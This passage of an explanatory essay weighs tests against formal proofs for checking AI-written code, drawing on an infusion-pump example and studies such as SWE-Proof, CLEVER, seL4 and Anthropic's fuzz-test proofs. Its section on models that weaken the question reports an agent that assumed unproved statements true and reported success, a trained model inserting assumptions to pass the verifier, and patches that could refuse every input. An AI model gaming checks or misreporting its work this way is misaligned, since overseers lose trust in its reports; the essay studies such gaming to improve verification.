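All of these studies start with a fault that somebody has already noticed. An automated check on a new change has to find faults that nobody has reported, so it needs a way to recognise them. Memory errors are fairly easy to confirm because they crash the program or trigger a tool that watches for them, but a program with a *logic bug* keeps running and produces the wrong result, like the pump that omits the factor of 60. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work.

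*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the study compared four ways of using an AI model to find such bugs. The researchers took 21 old logic bugs from four projects, including the database SQLite and the compression library zstd, and gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix. The model had to submit an input on which the faulty and fixed versions gave different results. It could try up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs per bug. In half of the trials, the researchers also told the model which rule the code should obey.

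| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model reviews the code as an agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| The model attempts an informal proof that the code is correct | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution directed by the model | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 |

*Symbolic execution* treats a program's inputs as unknowns and uses a solver to find which values lead the program down each path. Given the rule, the model found 13 bugs while preparing the code for symbolic execution, but the tool confirmed only two of them.

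Fuzzing was one of the filters behind the good patching results in DARPA's competition, where most flaws caused crashes. In this study, fuzzing found no bugs until the researchers supplied the rule, and then it found one. A change can therefore pass days of fuzzing and still compute the wrong answer. The two methods that relied on the model to read the code did much better, and supplying the rule nearly doubled one method's score and more than doubled the other's. Newer models are also better at guessing the rule. When reviewing code without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

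An automated release check could not use this set-up unchanged. The researchers confirmed each find by comparing the faulty version with the fixed one, but a new change has no fixed version to compare against. The scoring also ignored inputs that revealed no fault, whereas a release check that raised hundreds of false alarms would be of little use.

*Property-based testing* can reveal logic bugs without a fixed version. The developer states a rule that should hold for a range of inputs, and a tool generates inputs that might break it. For the pump, the rule could be the requirement from regression verification that a dose per minute gives the same rate as sixty times that dose per hour. The tool can test this on any number of doses, but unlike a proof, it does not cover them all. Anthropic has built an agent that infers such rules from function names, comments and other hints in the code,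 though a wrong hint would produce a wrong rule.

An AI reviewer adds less if its job is to predict test results. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026), a model read 200 patches without running them and correctly predicted whether 93% of them would pass. That could save a lot of computing time. But the study defines a correct patch as one that passes the tests, so a reviewer with a perfect score would accept every wrong patch that the tests accept.

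### Why the proposer's skill matters

The same tests can be trustworthy with one proposer and nearly worthless with another. Suppose that a share *p* of candidates is correct, that the tests pass every correct one, and that they also pass a share *a* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted changes that are right is then:

p / (p + a × (1 − p))

If *a* is 5% and *p* is 0.2, this is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.2 / 0.24, or 83%. For other values of *p*, with the same tests:

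| Share of candidates that are correct | Share of accepted changes that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 51% |
| 0.01 | 17% |

In the last row, wrong candidates are so common that the small fraction that pass the tests still outnumber the correct ones. For 99% of accepted changes to be correct, the tests could pass at most about one in 400 wrong candidates when *p* is 0.2, and about one in 10,000 when *p* is 0.01.

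A generate-and-check loop can use a model that usually fails, as Meta's TestGen-LLM did, because an attempt that the filters catch wastes only computing time. Wrong attempts that pass the filters can do more harm, so a model that is wrong more often needs better filters.

An *a* of 5% is also too low for some common checks. In Le and colleagues' experiment, 44 of Opus 4.7's patches failed the developers' new tests, and 33 of those had stopped the crash. Replaying the crash therefore passed 75% of the wrong patches. For Sonnet 4.0 the figure was 38 of 63, or 60%. The newer model wrote fewer wrong patches, but the crash test caught a smaller share of them. Critics of testing would predict this, because a more skilful proposer is better at satisfying any check it knows about. So far, the drop in wrong patches has outweighed the weaker check, and a patch that stops the crash is more likely to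 be right if it comes from Opus 4.7 than from Sonnet 4.0.

### Retrying until something passes

Retries make the problem worse because they affect easy and hard tasks differently. Imagine 100 tasks. On 50 easy ones, half of the model's candidates are correct, and on 50 hard ones, only one in a hundred is. The tests pass every correct candidate and 5% of the wrong ones, and each attempt is independent of the others. On average:

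| Attempts allowed per task | Right changes released | Wrong changes released | Tasks with no release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25.5 | 3.7 | 70.8 |
| Up to three | 43.9 | 9.1 | 47.0 |
| Unlimited | 56.0 | 44.0 | 0 |

With unlimited attempts, every task eventually gets a change that passes its tests, so the developer would see a 100% success rate. But 44 of those changes would be wrong, about 2 on the easy tasks and the other 42 on the hard tasks, where the model was least able to help.

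A high number of attempts is a warning sign. In this example, an easy task needs about two attempts on average and a hard one about 17, so a change that passed on its fifteenth attempt deserves more scrutiny than one that passed on its first. Limiting attempts to three, rather than leaving them unlimited, loses 12 correct changes but avoids 35 wrong ones.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *Inference Scaling fLaws* that drawing more samples does not lower the chance that an accepted one is wrong, so an imperfect check limits accuracy however much computing is used. They tested this on two sets of short Python exercises, using larger test suites to find wrong answers that the original tests had accepted. Weaker models had a higher share of wrong answers among those accepted, as the formula predicts. A weak model would therefore never match the accuracy that a strong enough model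 reaches in one attempt, however many times it retried. If a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, the best number of attempts can be small.

In practice, retries are not independent, because the proposer learns about both the task and the tests from each failure. Iranmanesh and colleagues' later rounds suggest that more revisions do not by themselves make a patch safe. Their attacker got past 41% of the patches it faced in the first round, then 37%, 53% and 50% in the next three. Only 15 and 8 runs reached the last two rounds, so those percentages are rough, but they show no sign of falling, probably because the easy flaws are eliminated early and the hard ones remain. The attacker's finds did improve the patches, because each successful attack became a new test. Retrying is safer when the set of tests grows than when it stays the same, and this matters even more if an AI system keeps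 accepting changes to itself.

### Failures too rare to test for

Some software has to be so reliable that no amount of testing can show it is good enough. If a program fails on a share *q* of trials, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *q*, a tester needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − q)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

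Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − q) is approximately −q, so n is about 3/q. Solving for *q* gives about 3/n, the same limit that applies to a learned component after *n* examples without an error.

Butler and Finelli (1993) applied this reasoning to aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The usual target for an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on ten thousand. The test conditions would also have to match real flights, and after any change to the software, someone would have to show that the earlier test hours were still valid evidence.

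Combining several less reliable programs could reach this target if they failed independently. Three programs that each fail in one hour out of a thousand would then all fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argued that engineers can't assume this independence, and that confirming it would take as much testing as confirming the original target. Knight and Leveson (1986) had already found evidence against it. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, 27 programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. The case for layering checks also assumes that the checks fail independently.

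Most software does not need to be this reliable. A fault that affects one web session in 10,000 is a nuisance, and the 30,000 sessions needed to test for it are easy to collect. The 3/n rule is therefore a reason not to rely on tests for aircraft controls and infusion pumps, but hardly one for a photo-sharing site.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Nearly all the figures in this debate come from old bugs that researchers chose because they were serious, well documented or hard to fix. A better study would randomly sample changes that a working release loop had accepted. Independent reviewers would look for faults using tests and attacks that the proposer had never seen. They would count a change as wrong only if it broke a stated requirement or something users relied on, not because it was verbose. They would also review human-written changes from the same projects in the same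 way, without knowing which changes were human-written.

Finding no faults in a sample of 300 accepted changes would support a false acceptance rate below about 1%, and finding none in 3,000 would support a rate below 0.1%. The sample would need to include enough safety-relevant changes to judge them separately, since their rate could be high even if the average were low.

The study should also record how many attempts each change took and how much the proposer knew about the tests. If the defenders of tests are right, the share of wrong changes will be low, will fall as the owner adds different kinds of checks, and will stay low even for changes that needed many attempts. The critics expect that share to rise with the number of attempts, and expect better models to produce wrong changes that are harder to catch. Results so far support the defenders' claim that extra checks help, but they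 also support the critics' predictions for cases where a capable proposer works against a fixed, narrow check. No sample of this kind could be large enough for software that is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours.

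## Whether a formal specification says what was meant

Suppose the infusion pump's dosing function returns 0 for every order. A proof checker would be right to accept a proof that the rate stays between 0 and the limit of 20 mL/h, but the patient would receive no dopamine.

Nobody would release that pump, but it shows that with a proof, the hospital has to trust the specification instead of the code. The proof is therefore only worth having if the specification is easier to get right than the code.

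The stronger postcondition, with the factor of 60, rules out the pump that never runs:

rate = min(dose × weight × 60 / concentration, 20)

This is nearly a copy of the code, though. A developer who forgot the 60 in one could forget it in the other, and the proof would still succeed. De Millo and colleagues wanted the program and the specification to come from independent sources to guard against this danger.

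Some goals, such as avoiding harm to patients, cannot be stated formally at all. The evidence on how often specifications go wrong comes from easier cases, mostly programs whose behaviour can be written down completely.

### Five ways to get a specification wrong

*SWE-Proof* uses five properties to judge a specification. The pump could fail on any of them:

| Property | What it requires | A pump specification that fails |
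|---|---|---|
| Admissibility | The precondition excludes no input that correct code should handle | It covers only hourly orders |
| Soundness | Correct code can meet it | It demands exactly 13.125 mL/h from a motor that moves in tenths |
| Completeness | No faulty code can meet it | It demands only a rate from 0 to 20 mL/h |
| Sound assumptions | Everything it assumes about other code is true | It assumes that the order screen rejects a concentration of 0, but the screen accepts it |
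| Scope | It covers all the behaviour that the request calls for | It fixes the rate but leaves out the display, which should show the new unit |

The researchers call the last property "faithfulness", but a specification must have all five to require exactly what its writers meant. Too narrow a scope is easy to miss, because everything in the specification may be correct.

### Specifications for 500 real issues

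To find out how useful a good specification is, the researchers first produced one for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects. For each task, AI models wrote a formal specification, a program that meets it and a proof, in separate versions for three proof tools. The models worked from the issue, the developers' fix and the hidden tests.

One issue was that the axis cut off part of some histograms in the plotting library Matplotlib. The specification requires the plot's limits to form the tightest box around its points. Every point has to lie inside the box, and each side has to touch at least one point so that the box is no larger than necessary.

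The fix for this issue calls an existing function that returns the points. Proving properties of every function that a fix calls, directly or indirectly, would take far too much work, so the researchers wrote assumptions about the unchanged functions. In this case they assumed that, in one of its modes, the function returns every point in the original order. A fuzzer ran each unchanged function on generated inputs to look for a violation of its assumption. If it found one, or if the assumption was too weak to complete the proof, an AI agent revised the assumption.

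Each specification then had to survive a series of *gates*, which are checks that try to refute it:

- The proof tool has to accept the corrected program and reject the faulty one from before the fix.
- The proof tool has to reject at least 80% of the mutants of the corrected program. Over these tasks and a second benchmark, it rejected 25,163 of 25,457.
- AI auditors try to write a wrong program that meets the specification. They also look for inputs on which the specification conflicts with the project's real behaviour.
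- A test program runs the corrected program and the project's own code on a large number of generated inputs and compares the results.
- Another auditor goes through the corrected program step by step to confirm that it makes the same change as the developers' fix.

When an attack succeeded, the researchers revised the specification and kept the attack as a permanent test. The auditors found almost nothing wrong with the finished specifications, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had already revised or dropped any specification with a known flaw.

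In the second benchmark, 22 of 266 tasks had no usable specification with any of the three tools. In most of these, the developers had only moved or renamed code, which does not change the values it computes.

### Three boundaries that no proof crosses

*SWE-Proof* identifies three places where its guarantee rests on testing and judgement.

1. **Between the intent and the specification.** The issue is in ordinary English, so nobody can prove that a formula matches it.
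2. **Between an assumption and the function it describes.** Fuzzing can show that an assumption is false, but millions of successful runs do not prove it true.
3. **Between the proved program and the patch.** The proof tool checks a program in its own language, while the project runs ordinary Python. Somebody has to confirm that the two do the same thing.

Amazon's Cedar also has the third boundary, between its Lean model and its production code. Writing the production code in the proof tool's own language mostly removes this boundary, but the first one remains no matter how the developer works.

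### What a correct specification was worth

The researchers gave the 500 issues to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 under several conditions. An issue counted as resolved if the patch passed the hidden tests. Where the model used a proof tool, the figure is an average over the three tools:

| What the model had | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| The issue alone | 85.0% |
| The issue and a proof tool, with the model writing its own specification | 84.8% |
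| The issue and the location of the fix | 88.2% |
| The issue, a proof tool and a correct specification | 95.1% |

A correct specification cut the failures by two thirds. It also shows which functions to change, but that information alone added only 3.2 points, so most of the gain came from the rest of the specification. A specification that the model wrote for itself brought no meaningful gain. Compared with working unaided, the model gained 0.6 points with the best of the three tools and lost 1.2 with the worst.

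The 95.1% is probably an upper limit on what specifications can do, because the models that wrote the correct ones had seen the developers' fix and the hidden tests. For a minority of tasks, the tests check behaviour that the issue never mentions, so the specification gave Opus 4.8 information it could not have worked out.

The hidden tests also miss some mistakes. When auditors wrote new tests to find differences from the developers' fix, the share of issues with an acceptable patch fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. *SWE-Proof* reports this drop as 26.8%, which is a share of all 500 issues and amounts to nearly a third of the patches that had passed.

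When the researchers gave the model the requirements in structured English, it resolved 97.8% of the issues, slightly more than with a formal specification, but only 80.0% survived the auditors' search for differences. With formal specifications, 94.2% survived the stricter scoring. The researchers conclude that only a formal specification closes this gap. The comparison is not quite fair, because the stricter scoring differed. Patches written from formal specifications did not face the same search. They had to match a program that provably met the specification, so they could pass and still differ from the developers' fix in some way that the specification leaves open.

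### What the model left out

In a separate test, Opus 4.8 had to write a specification and a program that met it, but no patch. Three AI auditors then judged the specification on the five properties, running the proof tool and the project's code. On average, 56% of the specifications passed.

The scope was too narrow in 42.5% of the specifications, and 13.1% were unsound. Each of the other three properties failed in less than 4%. Opus 4.8 usually described the functions it covered correctly, but it often left out part of what the issue required. Stronger models have appeared since and may leave out less.

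For example, Django's date-entry widget crashed if someone entered the year 1234567821345678. The code already handled impossible dates by returning the day, month and year as text. Opus 4.8 fixed the crash by extending this fallback to oversized years. It specified that the program must use the fallback for any date that Python rejects, and the proof tool accepted the program at the first attempt.

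The developers' fix returns "0-0-0" for an oversized year, so the form reports an error. The model's patch returned "1234567821345678-1-1" and failed the hidden tests. The specification had only two outcomes, accepted and rejected, and left out the text that the widget returns, so both patches met it and a better proof would not have helped. In the same run, 69 of the 500 attempts ended with a valid proof and a patch that failed the tests.

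The researchers also audited the specifications the model wrote with its patches. When the patch failed the hidden tests, 92.3% of the specifications failed the audit, compared with 50.5% when the patch passed. Better specifications went with better patches, though this may be only because hard issues lead to bad versions of both. The second figure matters more, because it means that for about half of the successful patches, the model got the code right without much help from the proof.

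### Proofs of almost nothing

A program can also pass a proof tool when it has no real specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reran an existing method in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny's verifier checks it, and a translator turns it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises, with ten attempts at each.

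The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but Vempaty and colleagues found that only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that mentioned something defined in a separate specification. On two other sets of exercises, the shares were 2.7% and 2.3%.

Most of the accepted programs (94.7%) had no postcondition. Dafny had proved basic facts about them, such as that the code finishes. The example in the prompt, which came from the original method, had no postcondition either, and Opus 4.7 probably copied its form. The example did include test cases, but Dafny assumes that such cases pass without proving it.

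Vempaty and colleagues warn that a missing tie does not prove that a specification is empty. A postcondition written directly into the program, such as "the result is twice x", can be complete without mentioning anything else. A useless postcondition can also pass if it mentions a condition that is always true. Most of the programs worked, since 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's ordinary tests. The 99.1% is misleading only if it is read as the share of programs proved correct.

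Their own system produces Rust and rejects any program without a tie. Of the programs whose parts had all passed both the verifier and the tie check, 11.5% failed hidden tests on one set of exercises (124 of 1,080) and 14.8% on another (229 of 1,545). These totals do not separate the causes of failure. The obvious candidate is a specification that missed the requirement, but the translation into Rust, the test program or the tests themselves could also be at fault.

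A function that should return the largest number in a list illustrates the likely problem. Its specification has a condition called MaxCorrect, which requires only that the result is not negative. A function that always returns 0 passes both checks, even for the list 5, 3, 7. The specification is too weak, as it was for the zero-rate pump, but the name MaxCorrect could reassure a reader that it is adequate.

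### Mistakes in specifications that people wrote

One response is to have people write the specifications. CLEVER, a benchmark for proving programs correct in Lean, includes human-written specifications for 161 short exercises. For each exercise, a model must write its own specification from an English description and prove it equivalent to the human one. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the human specification.

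In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, on the CLEVER benchmark. When an agent could not prove the two specifications equivalent, it often argued that the reference was wrong, and it was usually right. The audit found that 80 of the 161 references were arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

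In 21 cases the reference misinterpreted the exercise. In 48, the mistake was in how its writer had expressed the idea in Lean. The most common slip, in 15 exercises, was to write "and" in place of "if … then". Compare these two requirements for the pump:

dose ≥ 0 and rate = min(dose × weight × 60 / concentration, 20)
if dose ≥ 0, then rate = min(dose × weight × 60 / concentration, 20)

The two specifications agree on every valid order. But if someone enters a dose of −5, the first is false whatever the pump does, so no program can meet it for every input. The second places no requirement on the pump when the order is invalid.

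Missing brackets caused 12 more errors. Suppose someone wants to limit every rate to 20 mL/h and also fix the rate for doses per minute, and writes:

rate ≤ 20 ∧ unit = per minute → rate = dose × weight × 60 / concentration

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". Lean groups everything before the arrow together, so the specification requires the right rate only if the rate is at most 20 *and* the unit is per minute. A pump that delivered 500 mL/h would satisfy the specification, because the part before the arrow would be false. A reader who knows what the writer intended can easily overlook this.

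A failed proof can expose such a mistake, but the three agents still proved programs correct for 34, 33 and 24 of the exercises with a flawed reference. Trying to prove a program correct revealed only about half of the flaws. Flaws that weakened the specification were the hardest to notice this way. Claude completed a proof for 13 of the 17 exercises with such a flaw, but for only 21 of the other 64. These flaws are also worse for safety, because a specification that is too weak lets a bad change through, while one that is too strict blocks a good change.

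Sometimes the problem was an ambiguous English description. One exercise requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but doesn't specify whether a single-digit month is acceptable. In 13 exercises, the reference was sound but none of Claude's specifications matched it, because Claude had followed a different but also defensible reading of the English.

According to the audit, Claude wrote better specifications than people had. Of the 161 it wrote with some guidance, 157 were judged valid readings of the exercise. Claude was also the judge, although Sosso and colleagues inspected its output. The rate is probably higher than the 56% in *SWE-Proof* because the tasks differ. A short exercise involves one function and a paragraph of English, so there is little to leave out, whereas a fix to Django can affect behaviour that the issue barely mentions.

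Engineers in industry, who have to use and maintain their specifications, probably also get them wrong less than half the time. But some of CLEVER's specifications were wrong even though they were short and their writers had example inputs and outputs to compare them with, so human authorship clearly doesn't guarantee a correct specification.

### Cryptographic code that passed its proofs

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) reports on a larger project, in which AI agents wrote cryptographic and network software in SPARK, a form of the Ada language designed for proof. The agents wrote nearly all of the code, which runs to about 78,000 lines. The proof tool generated 49,280 statements that had to be true and proved them all, but it missed at least two serious faults.

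The first was in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The scheme comes in several sizes, and part of the agent's program packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. The program passed its proofs, and for the smallest size it also passed the official test vectors, which are published inputs with their correct outputs. Only the vectors for the larger sizes exposed the fault.

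The second was in a program for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The agent swapped two of the values that go into the encryption keys. Every proof succeeded, and the program completed the opening exchange with a computer running OpenSSH, which different people had written, but the first encrypted message failed. If the agent had tested its program only against a second copy, both copies would have made the same swap and communicated without trouble.

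For both programs, the tool had proved only that the code was free of run-time errors such as overflows and reads outside an array. The proofs did not cover whether the code computed the right result. Philipp nevertheless presents the FrodoKEM fault as a correct proof of a wrong specification. The two faults are good evidence that a large number of proved statements can leave the most important requirement uncovered, but they are of little help in estimating how often full specifications are wrong.

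The tool proved that the code for some simpler components, including the AES cipher, computed the intended function. But an AI agent had written the specification, and a person had to compare it with the published standard.

### Models that weaken the question

An AI model that cannot complete a proof can reduce what has to be proved. When an agent in Philipp's project failed to prove some of the required statements, it told the proof tool to assume they were true and reported success. A person noticed, and the agent's instructions now forbid this. Later the agent excluded many sections of code from the proof. An automatic ban on exclusions would not work, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof.

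Training a model on the verifier's results can encourage it to do this more often. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such training using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. The score depended on how much of the required proof an attempt completed, so some failed attempts scored higher than others. On *SWE-Proof* tasks that the model had not seen in training, the share for which it wrote a program and proved it correct rose from 56.3% to 100%.

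A model could also earn a high score by weakening the specification or by assuming what it was supposed to prove. An automatic audit therefore compares the submitted specification with the original and searches for new assumptions. The audit's result overrides the verifier's, and a program containing an assumption of what it was meant to prove scores lower than no program. In one attempt, the model found that no program could meet the specification and inserted an assumption to get round this. The verifier accepted the result, but the audit penalised it.

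During training, submissions that failed the audit became very rare, falling to 0.4% on one of the main tasks. The reported comparisons vary the score and the help the model received but always include the audit, so they do not show how much cheating the audit prevented.

The audit would protect a wrong specification just as well as a right one. When the trained model had to supply a patch for the real project along with the proved program, it completed the proof for up to 89.9% of the issues but resolved at most 72.5%. Some of the patches that did not resolve their issues may not have matched the program that the model had proved. This kind of mismatch is the third boundary in *SWE-Proof*.

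### Ways to test a specification

Developers can test a specification much as they test code. Suppose the hospital is adding doses per minute to the pump, and several people suggest specifications for the new orders. Each one in this table would get past the tests in the rows above it:

| Test | Specification it rejects | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The old code must fail | The rate never exceeds 20 mL/h | The old pump already meets it |
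| Mutants must fail | Each new order gets a rate above 0 and at most 20 mL/h | The version without the factor of 60 meets it |
| The postcondition must be right on worked examples | rate = min(dose × weight / concentration, 20) | It rejects the correct 13.125 mL/h and accepts 0.22 |
| People must agree with it | rate = min(dose × weight × 60 / concentration, 20) | A pharmacist knows that some patients need more than 20 mL/h of dopamine |

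The third specification passes the mutation test if its writer made the same mistake in the code. The mutants are then variations on a wrong program, and the specification rejects every variation that changes the rate, as the test requires.

Requiring the old code to fail the specification takes little effort and catches specifications that the old code already satisfies. Passing this check shows only that the specification excludes one particular fault. The specification for Django's date widget would have passed, because the old code crashed and the specification did not allow crashes.

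**Mutants** test many more faults, but they can only alter what the program already contains. The program behind the date widget's proof had no text, so no mutant could have revealed that the text was missing. Some mutants also survive for good reason, such as changing a value that nobody uses, so *SWE-Proof* does not require all mutants to be rejected.

One way to check a specification is to turn its postcondition into a small program and run it on outputs known to be right or wrong. Vempaty and colleagues did this for 1,316 programs that their system had proved and that had also passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed the full set of checks, which also covers the precondition. By this measure, most of the programs were right but had specifications that did not match the requirement.

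Testing a specification on examples misses any requirement that none of the examples exercises. For example, other researchers tested CLEVER's specifications on automatically generated inputs and flagged 18 of them, but the later audit found 80.

Human reviewers can notice that a specification rests on a wrong idea of what the software should do, which tests based on the same idea can't reveal. They are much worse at spotting small errors such as a missing bracket. Review can also take a lot of work, because a specification can be much longer than the change it covers. Ma and colleagues report that the median specification in *SWE-Proof* is 117 lines long, while the median fix adds four lines of code and removes two.

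CLEVER's team missed 80 errors when writing its specifications, but acknowledged all of them once somebody explained them. People may be better at judging a specific objection than at finding one. A reviewer could use a solver to generate surprising cases that the specification allows. A pharmacist who would not notice the bracket in a line of Lean would see at once that 500 mL/h is wrong.

These tests work best when the person or model writing them did not also write the specification. This is why OpenSSH caught the swapped values. Philipp warns that an agent that writes both the code and its tests can make the same wrong assumption in both, so the tests pass.

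Most of the gates in *SWE-Proof* also need the developers' fix, which does not yet exist for a new change. Regression verification can use the old version of the software instead, so people have to specify only the new behaviour. For the pump, that is the one line about doses per minute, which a pharmacist could check against a few rows of the hospital's dopamine chart.

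## Whether proofs can be written and kept up for real software

Once the hospital has a specification it trusts, someone has to prove that the pump's code meets it, and prove it again after each edit. For decades, this work took experts so long that critics thought it would never be worth the expense for ordinary software.

Since 2025, AI agents have made writing a first proof much less work. Their effect on maintaining proofs is less clear, because researchers have mostly measured how much agents can prove and rarely how much they have to prove again after an edit.

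### What seL4 cost

The verified operating system kernel seL4 is the standard example of how much effort proofs used to take. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and its proof has 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Pre-QED* that the kernel took about two person-years to build and about twenty to verify.

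The seL4 proof seems to have worked as intended. seL4's developers report no functional defect in the verified code, now about 10,000 lines, since they finished the main proof in 2009. They did find small defects in every kind of code that the proof leaves out, such as startup code, so the lack of reported defects in the verified code is not because nobody looked.

The kernel also changed while the team was proving it. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues described the cost of those changes in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009):

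| Change to the kernel | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|
| A local optimisation that users cannot notice | Little, and roughly in proportion to the size of the change |
| A new system call that combines existing ones, written in a day | Less than a person-week |
| A new way for programs to reply to each other, affecting under 5% of the code | About a person-year |
| Interrupts and memory management, which took several person-months to write | 1.5 to 2 person-years |

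The effort of updating the proofs depended less on how many lines changed than on how many other parts of the kernel relied on them. De Millo and colleagues, who doubted that a proof could still hold after even a one-line edit, were therefore too pessimistic about small changes. But a team that often made changes like the third one would have spent most of its time on proofs.

### Rerunning the proofs on every change

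Amazon's s2n is an open-source implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. In *Continuous Formal Verification of Amazon s2n* (2018), Chudnov and colleagues describe how they proved parts of it correct, including the code that detects altered messages and the code that generates random numbers. An automatic system reruns both the proofs and the tests whenever a programmer changes the code.

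Most edits need no new proof work because these proofs are automated rather than written out step by step. Engineers specified what each function should compute, and a tool analyzes the C code and uses a solver to check whether it always matches the specification. If a programmer rewrites the inside of a function, the tool repeats the check. An engineer has to update the tool's description of the inputs when a change alters what the function receives or how the program arranges its data.

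Cryptographic code is well suited to proof because its functions are short, published standards define the right answers, and a small edit can do great damage. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes how a faulty change by the Debian project to OpenSSL, a TLS library, left secret keys guessable. However, the proofs for s2n, another TLS library, cover only parts of its code.

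### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, tried to prove security properties of many ordinary libraries at once. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved such properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

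Nobody wrote a specification for these libraries. Their developers already had *fuzz tests*, short programs that pass a string of bytes to a library and fail if it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests on generated inputs. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into the theorem that it passes on every input smaller than 64 MB. Lim and colleagues describe the steps:

1. A compiler combines the library and its fuzz test into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It adds checks that make the program crash if it reads or writes memory it should not.
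2. A tool combines this program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem. The program must finish normally, with no memory error or failed assertion, whatever the input and however the modelled Linux responds.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq.
4. Rocq's proof checker accepts or rejects it.

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so random testing can try only a tiny fraction of them. Some fuzz tests also check results, for example that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, and the theorem then covers that property too.

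Claude completed proofs for 239 entry points, the functions through which the fuzz tests call the libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq and that the proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions is about 600,000 lines long, or about 33 per instruction. Each of these proofs is longer than seL4's but establishes much less, because most show only that a program does not crash, while seL4's covers everything the kernel does.

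EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications of targets that Claude could not prove, but does not say how many there were. The total of 239 is impressive, but the success rate cannot be calculated without that number.

The project also included two proofs about the results that programs produce. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression algorithm follows its published standard. It also generated an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it matches a formal description of CPython, the standard interpreter. To test that description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET says the rest were known edge cases.

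### How a stuck proof exposes a bug

Claude found hundreds of bugs while writing the proofs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to generate. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

Lim and colleagues give an illustrative example of how a proof can expose such a bug. A library hands out the contents of a buffer in pieces. Let *cap* be the buffer's length, *pos* the number of bytes already read and *len* the number requested. The next read is safe only if:

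pos + len ≤ cap

The library's code limits *len* to *cap*, but it should limit it to the bytes left, *cap − pos*. On the first read, *pos* is 0, so the mistake makes no difference. Suppose the buffer holds 64 bytes and a program reads 40 bytes twice. For the second read, the proof needs 40 + 40 ≤ 64, which is false, and the library reads 16 bytes past the end. A prover that fails here can find the values that break the inequality, which give a failing input. If a patch limits *len* to *cap − pos*, then *pos + len* is at most *pos + (cap − pos) = cap*, and the proof succeeds.

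When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library. The tool then generated a new theorem about the exact program the patch produced, and Claude had to prove that theorem to verify the patch.

A patch could make the no-crash theorem easy to prove by refusing every input. To discourage this, Anthropic and Theorem penalised patches, rewarded Claude for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged patches for auditing. A proof of which inputs a patch affects is close to regression verification. It is more useful to anyone deciding whether to release the patch than the no-crash theorem, which does not show that the library still works as intended.

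Lim and colleagues chose their example to make a different criticism, which is that a proof about a fuzz test covers only one way of using a library, and calling the library "verified" would mislead its users. The library's fuzz test reads once and stops, so *pos* is always 0 when it reads. The proof of that test succeeds even though the bug is still in the library.

Lim and colleagues' alternative is a test that turns its input into any sequence of calls that the library's rules allow. They used AI agents to write such tests for 29 libraries and checked the tests by hand. The theorems about these tests are harder to prove, because the sequence can be of any length and the effect of each call can depend on earlier ones. They published the theorems as challenges for others to prove, so the October results are poor evidence of how much work the stronger proofs would take.

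### Proving Signal's protections

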